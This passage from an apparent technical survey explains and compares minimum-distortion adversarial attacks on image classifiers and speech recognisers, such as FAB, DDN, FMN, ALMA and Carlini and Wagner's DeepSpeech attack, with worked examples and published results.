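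SuperDeepFool is much faster than Carlini and Wagner's attack, taking 0.48 seconds on the wide residual network compared with 735. The difference in perturbation distance varies more between networks. On an ordinary MNIST network, the two attacks' distances were nearly equal, at 1.34 and 1.35. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, SuperDeepFool succeeded on every image with a median distance of 1.37, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 4.63% of them. DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of the same images, so the low figure reflects a failure of Carlini and Wagner's attack rather than the network's robustness.

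### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linearisation but pull every step back towards the original image. Each iteration of their attack, usually called FAB, has four parts:

1. Linearise the class boundaries at the current point and choose the nearest one, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the point on this flat boundary that is closest to the current point, and the point on it that is closest to the original image. Both must satisfy the box constraint.
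3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going about 5% further to make sure of crossing.
4. If the label has changed, record the result and move a tenth of the way back towards the original image.

The weight on the original image's projection is

α = (distance from the current point to the flat boundary) / (that distance + the distance from the original image to it),

with a cap of 0.1 in most of the experiments. If the current point is 0.02 from the flat boundary and the original image is 0.38 from it, α is 0.05. The weight is small because the linearisation was computed at the current point and is most reliable nearby. But the pull acts at every iteration, so the search moves along the boundary towards the original image instead of stopping at the first crossing. After the last iteration, FAB spends three forward passes searching the line between the original image and the best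 adversarial example for a closer crossing. (The printed formula for this search has a sign reversed. With scores of 1 at one end and −3 at the other, it would move away from the boundary.)

DeepFool ignores the box constraint during the projection and then clips the result, which can leave the point short of the boundary. For the linear classifier 3a + 4b − 5 from the first section, the smallest L1 change that takes (2, 1) to the boundary leads to (2, −1/4). If neither coordinate may be negative, clipping moves this to (2, 0), where the score is still 1, so the attack fails. FAB includes the box constraint in the projection and goes to (5/3, 0), which is on the boundary. For L1, L2 and L-infinity, this projection takes about as long as sorting the coordinates, which is negligible next to a pass through a deep network.

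Croce and Hein compared average L2 distances on six networks, counting only successful attacks:

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 attacks | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
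| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

On CIFAR-10, FAB and Carlini and Wagner's attack differ by at most about 1%. The large gap is on the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, and the averages understate it because the average of 1.76 leaves out the images on which Carlini and Wagner's attack failed altogether. At an L2 distance of 2, the network's accuracy was 64.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 15.6% after one run of FAB and 0.2% after a hundred.

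FAB uses two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, so one run of 100 iterations takes about 300 passes. Carlini and Wagner's attack was nominally limited to 40 values of c, with 10,000 steps each. It took 3,691 seconds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while ten runs of FAB took 1,209 seconds and a hundred took 12,093. FAB is therefore faster only with a modest number of runs, although ten were enough for most of its advantage.

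Some of SuperDeepFool's lead over Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 may come from the settings, although the networks also differ between studies. When Croce and Hein gave Carlini and Wagner's attack 40 values of c, it nearly matched FAB. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report about 90,000 gradients per image for the attack, which suggests nine values of c, and they found a wider gap between it and SuperDeepFool. Croce and Hein could not run the attack on their ImageNet networks, so they have no comparable result for the much larger gap on ImageNet.

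Geometric attacks also have an advantage against defences like distillation, which enlarge the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both gₖ and wₖ by 100, so the step stays the same. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network whose developers had claimed 31.4% accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. Projected gradient descent on cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. When they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered that to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% without rescaling.

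### Walking along the boundary

DeepFool and FAB start at or near the original image and move outwards. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class, such as another photograph from the same dataset. It finds a point on the boundary by bisecting between this image and the original in up to ten steps, then follows the boundary towards the original.

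Each step solves a small optimisation problem. It minimises the distance to the original image, under three conditions:

- the new point must lie on the linearised boundary,
- every pixel must stay in range, and
- the step must not be longer than a set limit, called the trust region.

The limit keeps the attack within the area where the linearisation is reasonably accurate. (As printed, the first condition has the wrong sign and would double the distance to the boundary instead of reducing it to zero.) Standard solvers were too slow and unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own algorithms for the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

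Suppose the attack in the ellipse example starts at (3, 0.5). Bisection brings it to about (1.73, 0.5), which is 0.73 from the original point. With a wide enough trust region, the next three steps reduce the distance to 0.48, 0.355 and 0.350.

The attack has no constant c because it doesn't trade distance against a loss. But it locates the boundary where the difference between two log-probabilities is zero, and that difference equals the difference between the two logits. Its gradient is therefore the same as that of Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, as Brendel and colleagues note.

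They tuned both attacks extensively, trying up to 96 settings for Carlini and Wagner's, and compared median L2 distances on 1,000 images per network:

| Network | Untargeted: Carlini and Wagner | Untargeted: Brendel and colleagues | Targeted: Carlini and Wagner | Targeted: Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | 3.24 | 1.15 | 4.79 | 1.70 |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | 2.78 | 1.62 | 4.06 | 2.31 |
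| MNIST, distilled | 1.09 | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

(Logit pairing is a defence that adds a term on the logits to adversarial training.)

The boundary attack generally came close to its final distance after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred iterations. The boundary attack was also less sensitive to its settings. Changing its trust region by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened its results by less than 15%, whereas a learning rate wrong by a factor of ten worsened the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack by almost 50%.

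The first row agrees well with Croce and Hein's results on the same network, the public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. FAB's accuracy figures imply a median distance between 1 and 1.5, and Brendel and colleagues found 1.15. The results of these two quite different geometric attacks indicate that Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimated the typical distance by a factor of two or more. Brendel and colleagues suggest that attacks which travel through regions far from the boundary can get stuck on misleading gradients. Their own attack stays close to the boundary, where they expect the gradients to be more reliable.

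### Where linearisation fails

A flat approximation is least useful where the gradient is small and changes quickly. At (0.1, 0), close to the centre of the same ellipse, the score is −3.99 and the gradient is only (0.2, 0), so DeepFool jumps 19.95 units along the a axis. Backing up to the boundary gives (2, 0), which is 1.9 from the starting point. The nearest boundary point is almost straight up, about 1 away.

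SuperDeepFool does no better here, because the perturbation to (2, 0) is exactly perpendicular to the boundary and the correction leaves it unchanged. The boundary points on either side of (2, 0) are closer to the start. Perpendicularity is necessary for a minimum, but it also holds at local maxima and at points that are closest only among their neighbours. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the DeepFool steps and the correction each converge under certain conditions, but they have no such proof for the combination. The targeted version of their attack failed on 1.8% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried, and they have not established why.

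Running an attack from several starting points can find closer adversarial examples. On the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.5 was 47.0% after one run of FAB, 20.6% after ten and 12.2% after a hundred. For about a third of the images, the single run missed an adversarial example within that distance that the hundred runs found.

In L-infinity, FAB did worse than projected gradient descent on this network even with a hundred restarts. At a distance of 0.325, FAB left 81.3% accuracy, while projected gradient descent left 64.7% with the same number of restarts. A fixed-budget attack such as projected gradient descent doesn't need to follow the boundary, which may be an advantage where the boundary bends sharply. Projected gradient descent also did slightly better than FAB in L2 and L-infinity on three networks for a reduced version of ImageNet.

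Geometric attacks also cannot recover gradients that a defence has removed. If wₖ is zero, DeepFool's step is undefined, and if wₖ points in a misleading direction, so does the step. An evaluator can often adapt projected gradient descent to a new defence by changing its loss. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues know of no equally general way to adapt a geometric attack, and they acknowledge that their own is vulnerable to gradient masking.

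## How do later attacks avoid searching for the trade-off constant?

Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c when comparing losses, which took up to 200,000 gradient steps for each image and target. Searching nine values with early stopping takes less computation but is still slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports that such a search took an average of 54,007 gradient computations per image on MNIST and 21,309 on ImageNet, where attacking 1,000 images took more than 35 hours on one GPU.

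The trade-off constant c is hard to guess in advance because the best value for an MNIST image could lie anywhere from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a roughly 65,000-fold range. Cutting the search short produces longer perturbations. With only 100 steps in total, the average ImageNet perturbation was 2 to 3.5 times as long as with the full search, even with a learning rate and starting c tuned for the dataset.

Later attacks need only one optimisation run. After every gradient step, they check whether the current image is adversarial and adjust either a limit on the distance or the weight on the loss accordingly.

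### A radius that shrinks and grows

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the attack proposed in the same paper, works only for L2. It keeps a perturbation δ and a radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, scale it to a set length, and add it to δ in the direction that favours a wrong label.
2. If the current image is adversarial, multiply ε by 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 1.05.
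3. Stretch or shrink δ until its length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to whole levels.

The gradient therefore sets only the direction of the perturbation, and successes and failures set its length. For example, if the image at radius 1 is adversarial, the radius shrinks to 0.95. If the image at that radius is also adversarial, the radius shrinks to 0.9025. If the attack then fails, the radius grows to about 0.948, and the attack uses the next gradient step to try to improve the direction at that radius.

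A success followed by a failure shrinks the radius slightly, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. The linear classifier from the first section, whose boundary is at an L2 distance of 1 from the point (2, 1), shows why this helps. The first gradient points directly at the boundary, so only the radius has to change. The unaltered input is not adversarial, so the radius first grows to 1.05, then becomes 0.9975, 1.0474, 0.9950 and so on. Every other step succeeds, at a distance 0.25% smaller than the previous success. After 39 steps the attack has an adversarial example at a distance of 1.0012.

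The 5% comes from rounding to whole levels, which makes 1/255 the smallest possible change. If each success shrinks the radius by 5%, a hundred in a row reduce it from 1 to about 0.006, which is just small enough to round to that change.

DDN uses cross-entropy even for untargeted attacks. In the penalty formulation, untargeted attacks with this loss worked badly because it has no lower limit and its initial gradient is tiny. Neither defect matters much in DDN, because the radius depends only on the predicted label and the attack rescales every gradient to the same length, although a gradient that rounds to exactly zero would still give the attack no direction. Some of the harm attributed to cross-entropy therefore came from combining it with a distance penalty.

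The average L2 distances for untargeted attacks were:

| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner, nine values of c | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

Each DDN step uses one gradient. With 100 steps, DDN took about 10 minutes to attack the 1,000 ImageNet images and failed on 0.4% of them. DeepFool's median distance on ImageNet was 0.27, smaller than DDN's 0.32 at 1,000 steps. The DDN figures are for rounded images, which may explain part of that difference.

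On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks, DDN's median distance was 1.90 and Carlini and Wagner's was 2.11. The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues had found 1.15 on the same network, so the search for c was evidently not the only reason the penalty attack overestimated the minimum distance there.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

DDN's rescaling doesn't carry over to every distance measure. Under L0 it would do nothing, since multiplying a perturbation by any nonzero number leaves the count of changed coordinates the same. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues treats ε as an upper limit instead. It leaves δ alone if δ is within the limit, and otherwise projects it back. For L0 this means keeping the ε largest changes and undoing the rest. The attack also works for L1, L2 and L-infinity. In its untargeted form:

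```
δ = 0;  ε = 0;  best = none
for k = 1 to K:
    m = true class's logit − highest other logit, at x + δ
    g = gradient of m with respect to the image
    if m ≥ 0:                        # not adversarial
        if best is none:
            ε = size of δ + m / (dual norm of g)
        else:
            ε = ε · (1 + γ_k)
    else:                            # adversarial
        if δ is no larger than best (or best is none):
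            best = δ
        ε = min(ε · (1 − γ_k), size of best)
    δ = δ − α_k · g / (L2 norm of g)
    project δ so that its size is at most ε
    clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1
return x + best
```

Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius ε with the distance formula for linear classifiers. In the ellipse example from the previous section, the margin at (1, 0.5) is 2 and its gradient has length 4.47, so the first radius is 0.447. A gradient step of length 1, projected back to this radius, gives the perturbation (0.2, 0.4). DeepFool stops at the same point. FMN counts it as a first success, shrinks the radius, and keeps turning δ towards the nearest boundary point, which is 0.350 from the original input.

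Both of FMN's step sizes decay along a cosine curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. The radius step γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and ends at 0.0001. FMN's radius therefore changes by only 0.01% at the last step, while DDN's still changes by 5%.

Like Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack, FMN can start from an image of another class. This can help when the gradient at the original input leads away from the nearest adversarial point. In the one-ReLU network with adversarial points at −2 and 1.75, a search from the original input at 0 follows the gradient to −2, while a search from 3 finds the closer point at 1.75.

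Pintor and colleagues compared attacks at 1,000 forward passes. FMN makes a backward pass at every step as well, so this is 2,000 queries when both kinds count. They tuned the attacks in two ways, choosing the best settings either for each image separately or once for the whole dataset. These are the median distances on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network:

| Measure | FMN, tuned per image | Best rival, tuned per image | FMN, tuned once | Best rival, tuned once |
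|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 9 | 8 | 33 | 152 |
| L1 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 4.18 | 49.83 |
| L2 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.59 |
| L-infinity | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.336 |

Tuning per image took twelve runs of FMN on every image, so the columns for a single setting are closer to what an evaluator would normally get. In those columns, FMN leads by a wide margin in L0 and L1 but loses in L-infinity. The gaps are unusually large on this network, however. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks, with one setting for all images, FMN changed a median of 11 values, compared with 28 for the only other L0 attack tested. In L2, FMN reached 0.67 and DDN reached 0.66.

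FMN usually gets close to its final distance quickly. With per-image tuning on the same CIFAR-10 network, its median distances were 8 values in L0, 3.04 in L1, 0.61 in L2 and 0.032 in L-infinity. It came within 10% of these distances after 48 forward passes in L0 and L1, 28 in L2 and 22 in L-infinity. It did worse than DDN on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, with a median L2 distance of 0.94 compared with 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on such networks.

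### Adjusting the weight during the run

An attack can also keep the penalty formulation and change the weight as it goes. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, take this approach with a method from constrained optimisation. Their attack, ALMA, minimises the distance plus a curved penalty on the original class's margin y, which is positive while the attack is failing:

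P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0,
P(y) = μy / (1 − ρy) if y < 0.

The multiplier μ plays the role of c. It is the slope of the penalty P at the boundary, where y = 0. A second parameter, ρ, controls how sharply the penalty curves. Each update sets μ to the slope of P at the current y. This raises μ if the attack has failed, because the slope there is steeper than the old μ, and lowers it if the attack has succeeded, because the slope is shallower. μ therefore settles only when y is zero.

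The one-dimensional example from the section on losses illustrates this. The squared distance is d², the margin is 1 − d and the boundary is at d = 1. If μ and ρ both start at 1 and the whole objective is minimised before each update, the first three minima are at d = 0.757, 0.904 and 0.966, while μ rises to 1.51, 1.81 and 1.93. μ converges to 2, the value that puts the minimum exactly on the boundary.

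Bisection uses only whether the attack succeeded at a given value of c. This update also uses the amount by which the attack missed, and it continues from the current perturbation, whereas Carlini's code restarts from the original image for each new c.

The curvature also fixes a problem with the plain margin. On the one-ReLU network, no value of c could put the minimum of x² + c·margin at the true answer, 1.75, but with μ = 0.875 and ρ = 2, the global minimum of x² + P(margin) is there. The attack is still a local search, because gradient descent from 0 would move left, away from this minimum.

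The textbook version of the method minimises the objective between updates. This was too slow for Rony and colleagues, so their attack, ALMA, updates μ after every gradient step. At first this made μ spike, and each spike pushed the perturbation far past the boundary. They therefore smooth μ with a moving average, which in runs of 1,000 steps gives the old value a weight of 90% and the new one 10%. On one MNIST image, smoothing reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and the margin has fallen by less than 5% over ten steps.

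ALMA measures the margin with a version of the DLR loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. ALMA needs only a gradient of the distance, not a projection, so it is easy to apply to new distance measures. Rony and colleagues tested it with L1, L2 and two measures designed to match human vision: CIEDE2000, a formula for the visible difference between colours, and LPIPS, which compares how another neural network represents the original and perturbed images.

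They also ran penalty attacks that search over nine values of c with up to 1,000 steps each. Each distance below is the geometric mean of the median distances for three networks on the same dataset.

| Measure | CIFAR-10: ALMA | CIFAR-10: search for c | ImageNet: ALMA | ImageNet: search for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.69 | 5.44 | 12.10 | 12.83 |
| L2 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
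| LPIPS | 0.0060 | 0.0047 | 0.0113 | 0.0207 |

ALMA used 2,000 queries per image, while the penalty attacks, which search for c, used between about 5,600 and 16,000. ALMA found shorter perturbations in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was LPIPS on CIFAR-10, where the penalty attack's perturbations were clearly shorter. In L2, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 steps per value of c left the penalty attack's medians unchanged to two decimal places, so most of the steps in the standard version of Carlini and Wagner's attack were unnecessary on these networks.

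With 1,000 steps, ALMA succeeded on every image, even against an MNIST network on which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded only 3% of the time. ALMA was weakest on ImageNet under the L1 norm, where its median perturbation was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for FMN, although FMN failed on about 6% of the images.

### Primal-dual attacks

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the attack as a game between two players. One changes the image to minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a loss, and the other sets the weights. The second player raises the weight on the loss if the current image is not adversarial and lowers it if it is. (The printed formula reverses these cases, but the explanation beside it is clear.) The first player uses a smooth version of the logit margin because it needs a gradient, while the second uses the label itself. Unlike in ALMA, the second player therefore treats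 an image that narrowly fails to be adversarial the same as one that fails by a wide margin.

Bisection needs a complete run to test each value of c, and it never returns to values it has ruled out. If one run fails because the optimiser got stuck, every later value of c will be higher than necessary. A method that changes the weight at every step can recover from such a failure. However, the optimiser then has no fixed function to minimise, and Matyasko and Chau also had to smooth their weight with a moving average.

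For L2 the game needs only ordinary gradient descent. The other measures have unhelpful gradients or none, so the attack takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, which reduces the size of the perturbation directly. If v is the perturbation after the gradient step, the operator finds the u that minimises

λ · (size of u) + ½ · (squared L2 distance between u and v).

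If the changes are 0.3, −0.05 and 0.12, the L1 operator with λ = 0.1 moves each one towards zero by 0.1, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.2, 0 and 0.02. The L0 operator with λ = 0.005 sets every change smaller than 0.1 in magnitude to zero and leaves 0.3 and 0.12 unchanged.

The L-infinity operator reduces the largest changes by a total of λ. This removes the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner encountered. With λ = 0.1, for example, it lowers changes of 0.5 and 0.499 both to 0.4495 in one step.

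Matyasko and Chau ran 500 steps from each of ten random starting points, then refined the best result for another 500, using 11,000 queries per image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average distances were 3.2 pixels in L0, 2.67 in L1, 0.204 in L2 and 0.0055 in L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.213 in L2, so the improvement was only about 4%. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the average L2 distance fell from 2.08 to 1.11, but Croce and Hein's FAB attack had already reached 1.12 with 100 restarts.

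### A smooth count of changed pixels

L0 is the hardest of the four measures for gradient methods because it has no useful gradient of its own. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation. Their attack, sigma-zero, adds up

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

over all coordinates, with σ = 0.001. A coordinate that hasn't changed contributes 0, and one that has changed a lot contributes almost 1. For the changes 0.3, 0 and −0.4 from the first section, the sum is about 1.98 and the true count is 2. A change of 0.03 contributes 0.47. The gradient is steepest for changes of about 0.02, where it is nearly 300 times as strong as at 0.3. It therefore removes small changes and hardly touches large ones.

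The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of coordinates, plus a loss. The loss is zero for an adversarial image and the logit margin plus 1 for any other image. In theory, this makes a trade-off constant unnecessary, because the divided sum is always below 1 and so every adversarial image scores lower than every non-adversarial one.

However, the added 1 contributes nothing to gradient descent, because it is constant on each side of the boundary and the attack sets its gradient to zero. Multiplying the remaining terms by the number of coordinates gives an ordinary penalty formulation, with c fixed at 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Sigma-zero therefore still has a trade-off constant, but uses a fixed value for it.

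Sigma-zero makes fine adjustments with a second mechanism, a threshold that starts at 0.3. After each gradient step, the attack sets every change below the threshold to zero. The threshold rises by 1% of the current step size when the image is adversarial and falls by the same amount when it isn't. The step size starts at 1 and decays along a cosine curve, and the attack scales each gradient so that its largest entry is 1. The first step therefore keeps a coordinate's change only if its gradient is at least 30% as large as the largest and the box constraint doesn't reduce the change below the threshold.

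Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings for up to 1,000 steps, which is 2,000 queries for sigma-zero. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks with extra unlabelled data, sigma-zero changed a median of 11 colour values, compared with 16 for Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack, 26 for FMN and 63 for the primal-dual attack. The boundary attack took more than six times as long per image as sigma-zero. On another CIFAR-10 network, trained against L1 attacks, sigma-zero changed 32 values and the boundary attack 34. On two MNIST networks, sigma-zero changed 16 and 9 pixels, while the boundary attack changed 18 on both.

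The comparison with FMN depends heavily on tuning. In Pintor and colleagues' earlier tests on the same CIFAR-10 network, FMN changed a median of 17 values with settings tuned once for the dataset and 11 with settings tuned for each image. Sigma-zero's advantage on this network is mainly that it reaches a median of 11 without tuning.

### Auto-PGD with a moving radius

A fixed-budget attack can also find minimum distances through repeated runs that bisect over the budget. Rony and colleagues did this with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. Its median L2 distance was 0.38 on CIFAR-10, the same as ALMA's, and 0.34 on ImageNet, just below ALMA's 0.35. But it needed about 10,700 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 12,200 on ImageNet.

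In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues published a version that needs only one run, for L1, L2 and L-infinity. It takes its radius rule largely from FMN and sets the first radius using the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it grows. The size of these changes decays along a cosine curve.

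The attack differs from FMN mainly in its gradient steps, whose length changes in proportion to the radius. If the radius falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the next step is 10% shorter. The attack also keeps Auto-PGD's checkpoints, where it can halve its step size and restart from the best adversarial example. For L1, it moves only some of the coordinates at each step and projects onto the L1 limit and the box constraint together, so that clipping doesn't spoil the projection.

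Scionis and colleagues give the new attack 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, per run. They report perturbation sizes only for groups of attacks, not for this attack on its own. Their selection procedure provides indirect evidence of its strength. Out of a budget of 4,000 queries, the procedure allocated the new attack 2,900 in L1 and 3,200 in L-infinity, but only 1,600 in L2, where the rest went to ALMA and the primal-dual attack.

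## What changes when the output is a sentence of speech rather than one label?

The logit margin compares the target class's logit with the largest logit among the other classes, which is simple when a network has ten or a thousand classes. A speech recogniser can output any sentence, so there is no list of classes to compare. It computes a separate set of logits for each short slice of the recording, and a decoding step turns all of them into text. An attack that targets a chosen sentence therefore needs a loss that connects all these sets of logits to that sentence.

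### Frames, blanks and alignments

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame it outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space and a special blank. A spoken letter usually lasts several frames, so the decoder first merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With "-" for the blank, "hh-e-ll-lo" becomes "hello". The blank between the two groups of l's keeps them from merging.

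An alignment of a phrase is any sequence with one symbol per frame that reduces to the phrase in this way. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all its alignments. Suppose a recording has three frames, the only letters are a and b, and the recogniser outputs these probabilities:

| Frame | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
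| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The phrase "ab" has five alignments: aab (0.108), abb (0.144), ab- (0.072), a-b (0.108) and -ab (0.054). Their probabilities add up to 0.486. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method used to train DeepSpeech, uses the negative logarithm of this sum as its loss. The CTC loss for "ab" is therefore −log 0.486, or 0.72.

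Even short phrases have too many alignments to list. A ten-letter phrase without double letters has about 4 × 10¹⁵ of them in one second of audio. But many alignments share their beginnings, so we can add up their probabilities frame by frame using running totals. After two frames of the example, the alignments that have reached the a have a total probability of 0.27, those in the blank after it 0.18, and those that have reached the b 0.24. All of these can end with b in the last frame, which gives (0.27 + 0.18 + 0.24) × 0.6 = 0.414. Only those already at the b can end with a blank, which adds 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. The total is again 0.486. For the ten-letter phrase, about 1,000 running totals replace the 4 × 10¹⁵ alignments.

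The ideal decoder would return the phrase with the highest total probability, but finding it can take too long. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the result. In the example, it gets abb and outputs "ab". Beam search keeps a limited number of promising partial phrases at each frame and adds together the probabilities of alignments that reduce to the same phrase.

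Greedy decoding and beam search can give different outputs. Suppose that in each of two frames, "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank (-) has probability 0.6. Greedy decoding outputs nothing, because the blank is more probable in both frames, and that alignment has probability 0.36. The phrase "a" has three alignments (aa, a- and -a) with a total probability of 0.64, so beam search outputs "a".

### Where CTC loss wastes effort

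In the three-frame example, greedy decoding already gives "ab", and "ab" is also the most probable phrase. An attack with this target has succeeded, yet the CTC loss is still 0.72 and its gradient is not zero. The gradient for a symbol's logit in one frame is the symbol's probability minus a share. The share is the part of the phrase's 0.486 that comes from alignments with that symbol in that frame. For the winning symbols it works out as follows:

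| Frame | Winning symbol | Probability | Share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.6 | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| 2 | b | 0.4 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| 3 | b | 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.25 |

Gradient descent raises logits whose gradient is negative, so here it pushes hardest in the frames where the right letter already leads clearly. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) encountered this in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* when trying to change a single sound in a sentence. The attack also acted on all the frames that already matched the target, which they attributed to the CTC loss.

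A margin loss for each frame avoids the waste. If the target alignment is abb, the target symbol has the highest score in every frame and the loss is zero. But fixing the alignment makes the loss stricter than necessary. In the second frame, a, b and the blank all lead to "ab" under greedy decoding, yet the loss requires b to have the highest score there.

### Houdini

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate: the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the length of the correct transcript. It changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, built it into a loss by multiplying it by a smooth quantity:

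loss = P(score of y − score of ŷ < γ) · error(ŷ, y).

Here y is the correct transcript, ŷ is the recogniser's current output, and γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The scores come from the same running totals as the CTC loss. If the correct transcript scores 1 below the current output and a quarter of the words are wrong, the loss is 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.21.

An untargeted attack maximises this loss. A targeted attack sets y to the target phrase and minimises the loss. Houdini then has two of the logit margin's useful properties. It compares the target only with the transcription that currently scores highest, and it is zero once the recogniser outputs the target exactly.

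Cisse and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, at four L-infinity budgets. At the smallest budget, the Houdini loss caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the CTC loss did. Houdini requires a rival phrase, and they used "Forty Two" for every recording, so some of the gain may come from having a definite phrase to move towards.

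Targeted attacks worked much less well. When the target sounded unlike the recording, the recogniser's output was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. Even in the two examples that Cisse and colleagues print, where the targets sound similar to the recordings, the output does not match the target exactly. For the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

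The scores may explain this failure. If they are probabilities, as the paper's description suggests, the gradient of the target's score is proportional to the target's probability, which is almost zero for a phrase that sounds nothing like the recording. The loss would then mostly push the recogniser away from its current output rather than towards the target. Losses on softmax probabilities had the same weakness in image attacks.

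### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner's attack can reach any target phrase. It has two stages, and the first uses the CTC loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, target), subject to peak(δ) ≤ τ.

The perturbation's peak is its largest change to any sample of the waveform, measured in decibels relative to the loudest sample of the recording. At −20 dB it is a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB a hundredth. Carlini and Wagner limit the peak instead of minimising it directly, for the same reason as in their L-infinity attack on images. They again lower the limit τ after each success until the attack fails. This resembles the shrinking radius of later image attacks, except that τ never rises after a failure.

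In practice, an attack produces the target transcript well before the CTC loss reaches zero. A loss of zero would guarantee the right transcript, as Carlini and Wagner point out, but it requires the phrase to have a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax never quite reaches. In one example that they plot, DeepSpeech outputs the target once the loss falls below about 10, which corresponds to a phrase probability of about 0.00005. Any distortion that the attack adds to lower the loss further is unnecessary.

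They tested this stage on the first 100 test recordings of Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten random wrong transcripts as targets for each. Every attack produced its target transcript exactly. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was typically about 3% of the recording's. In 95% of cases, the distortion was between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB.

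The second stage starts from this solution. It reads off the most likely symbol in each frame, which gives an alignment π, and keeps that alignment fixed. It then replaces the CTC loss with a sum of margins, one for each frame i:

Σ cᵢ · max(0, highest other output in frame i − output for πᵢ in frame i).

The paper prints the difference the other way round, so minimising the printed loss would push the target symbols' scores below the highest competing scores. It also defines the margin using probabilities but later calls the loss logit-based. The attack probably used logits, since margins on probabilities often failed in the image experiments.

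Each character has its own weight cᵢ because some characters are harder to produce than others. With a single c, the hardest character determines the weight for the whole phrase, so the easier ones get more weight than they need. The paper gives no rule for setting the separate weights.

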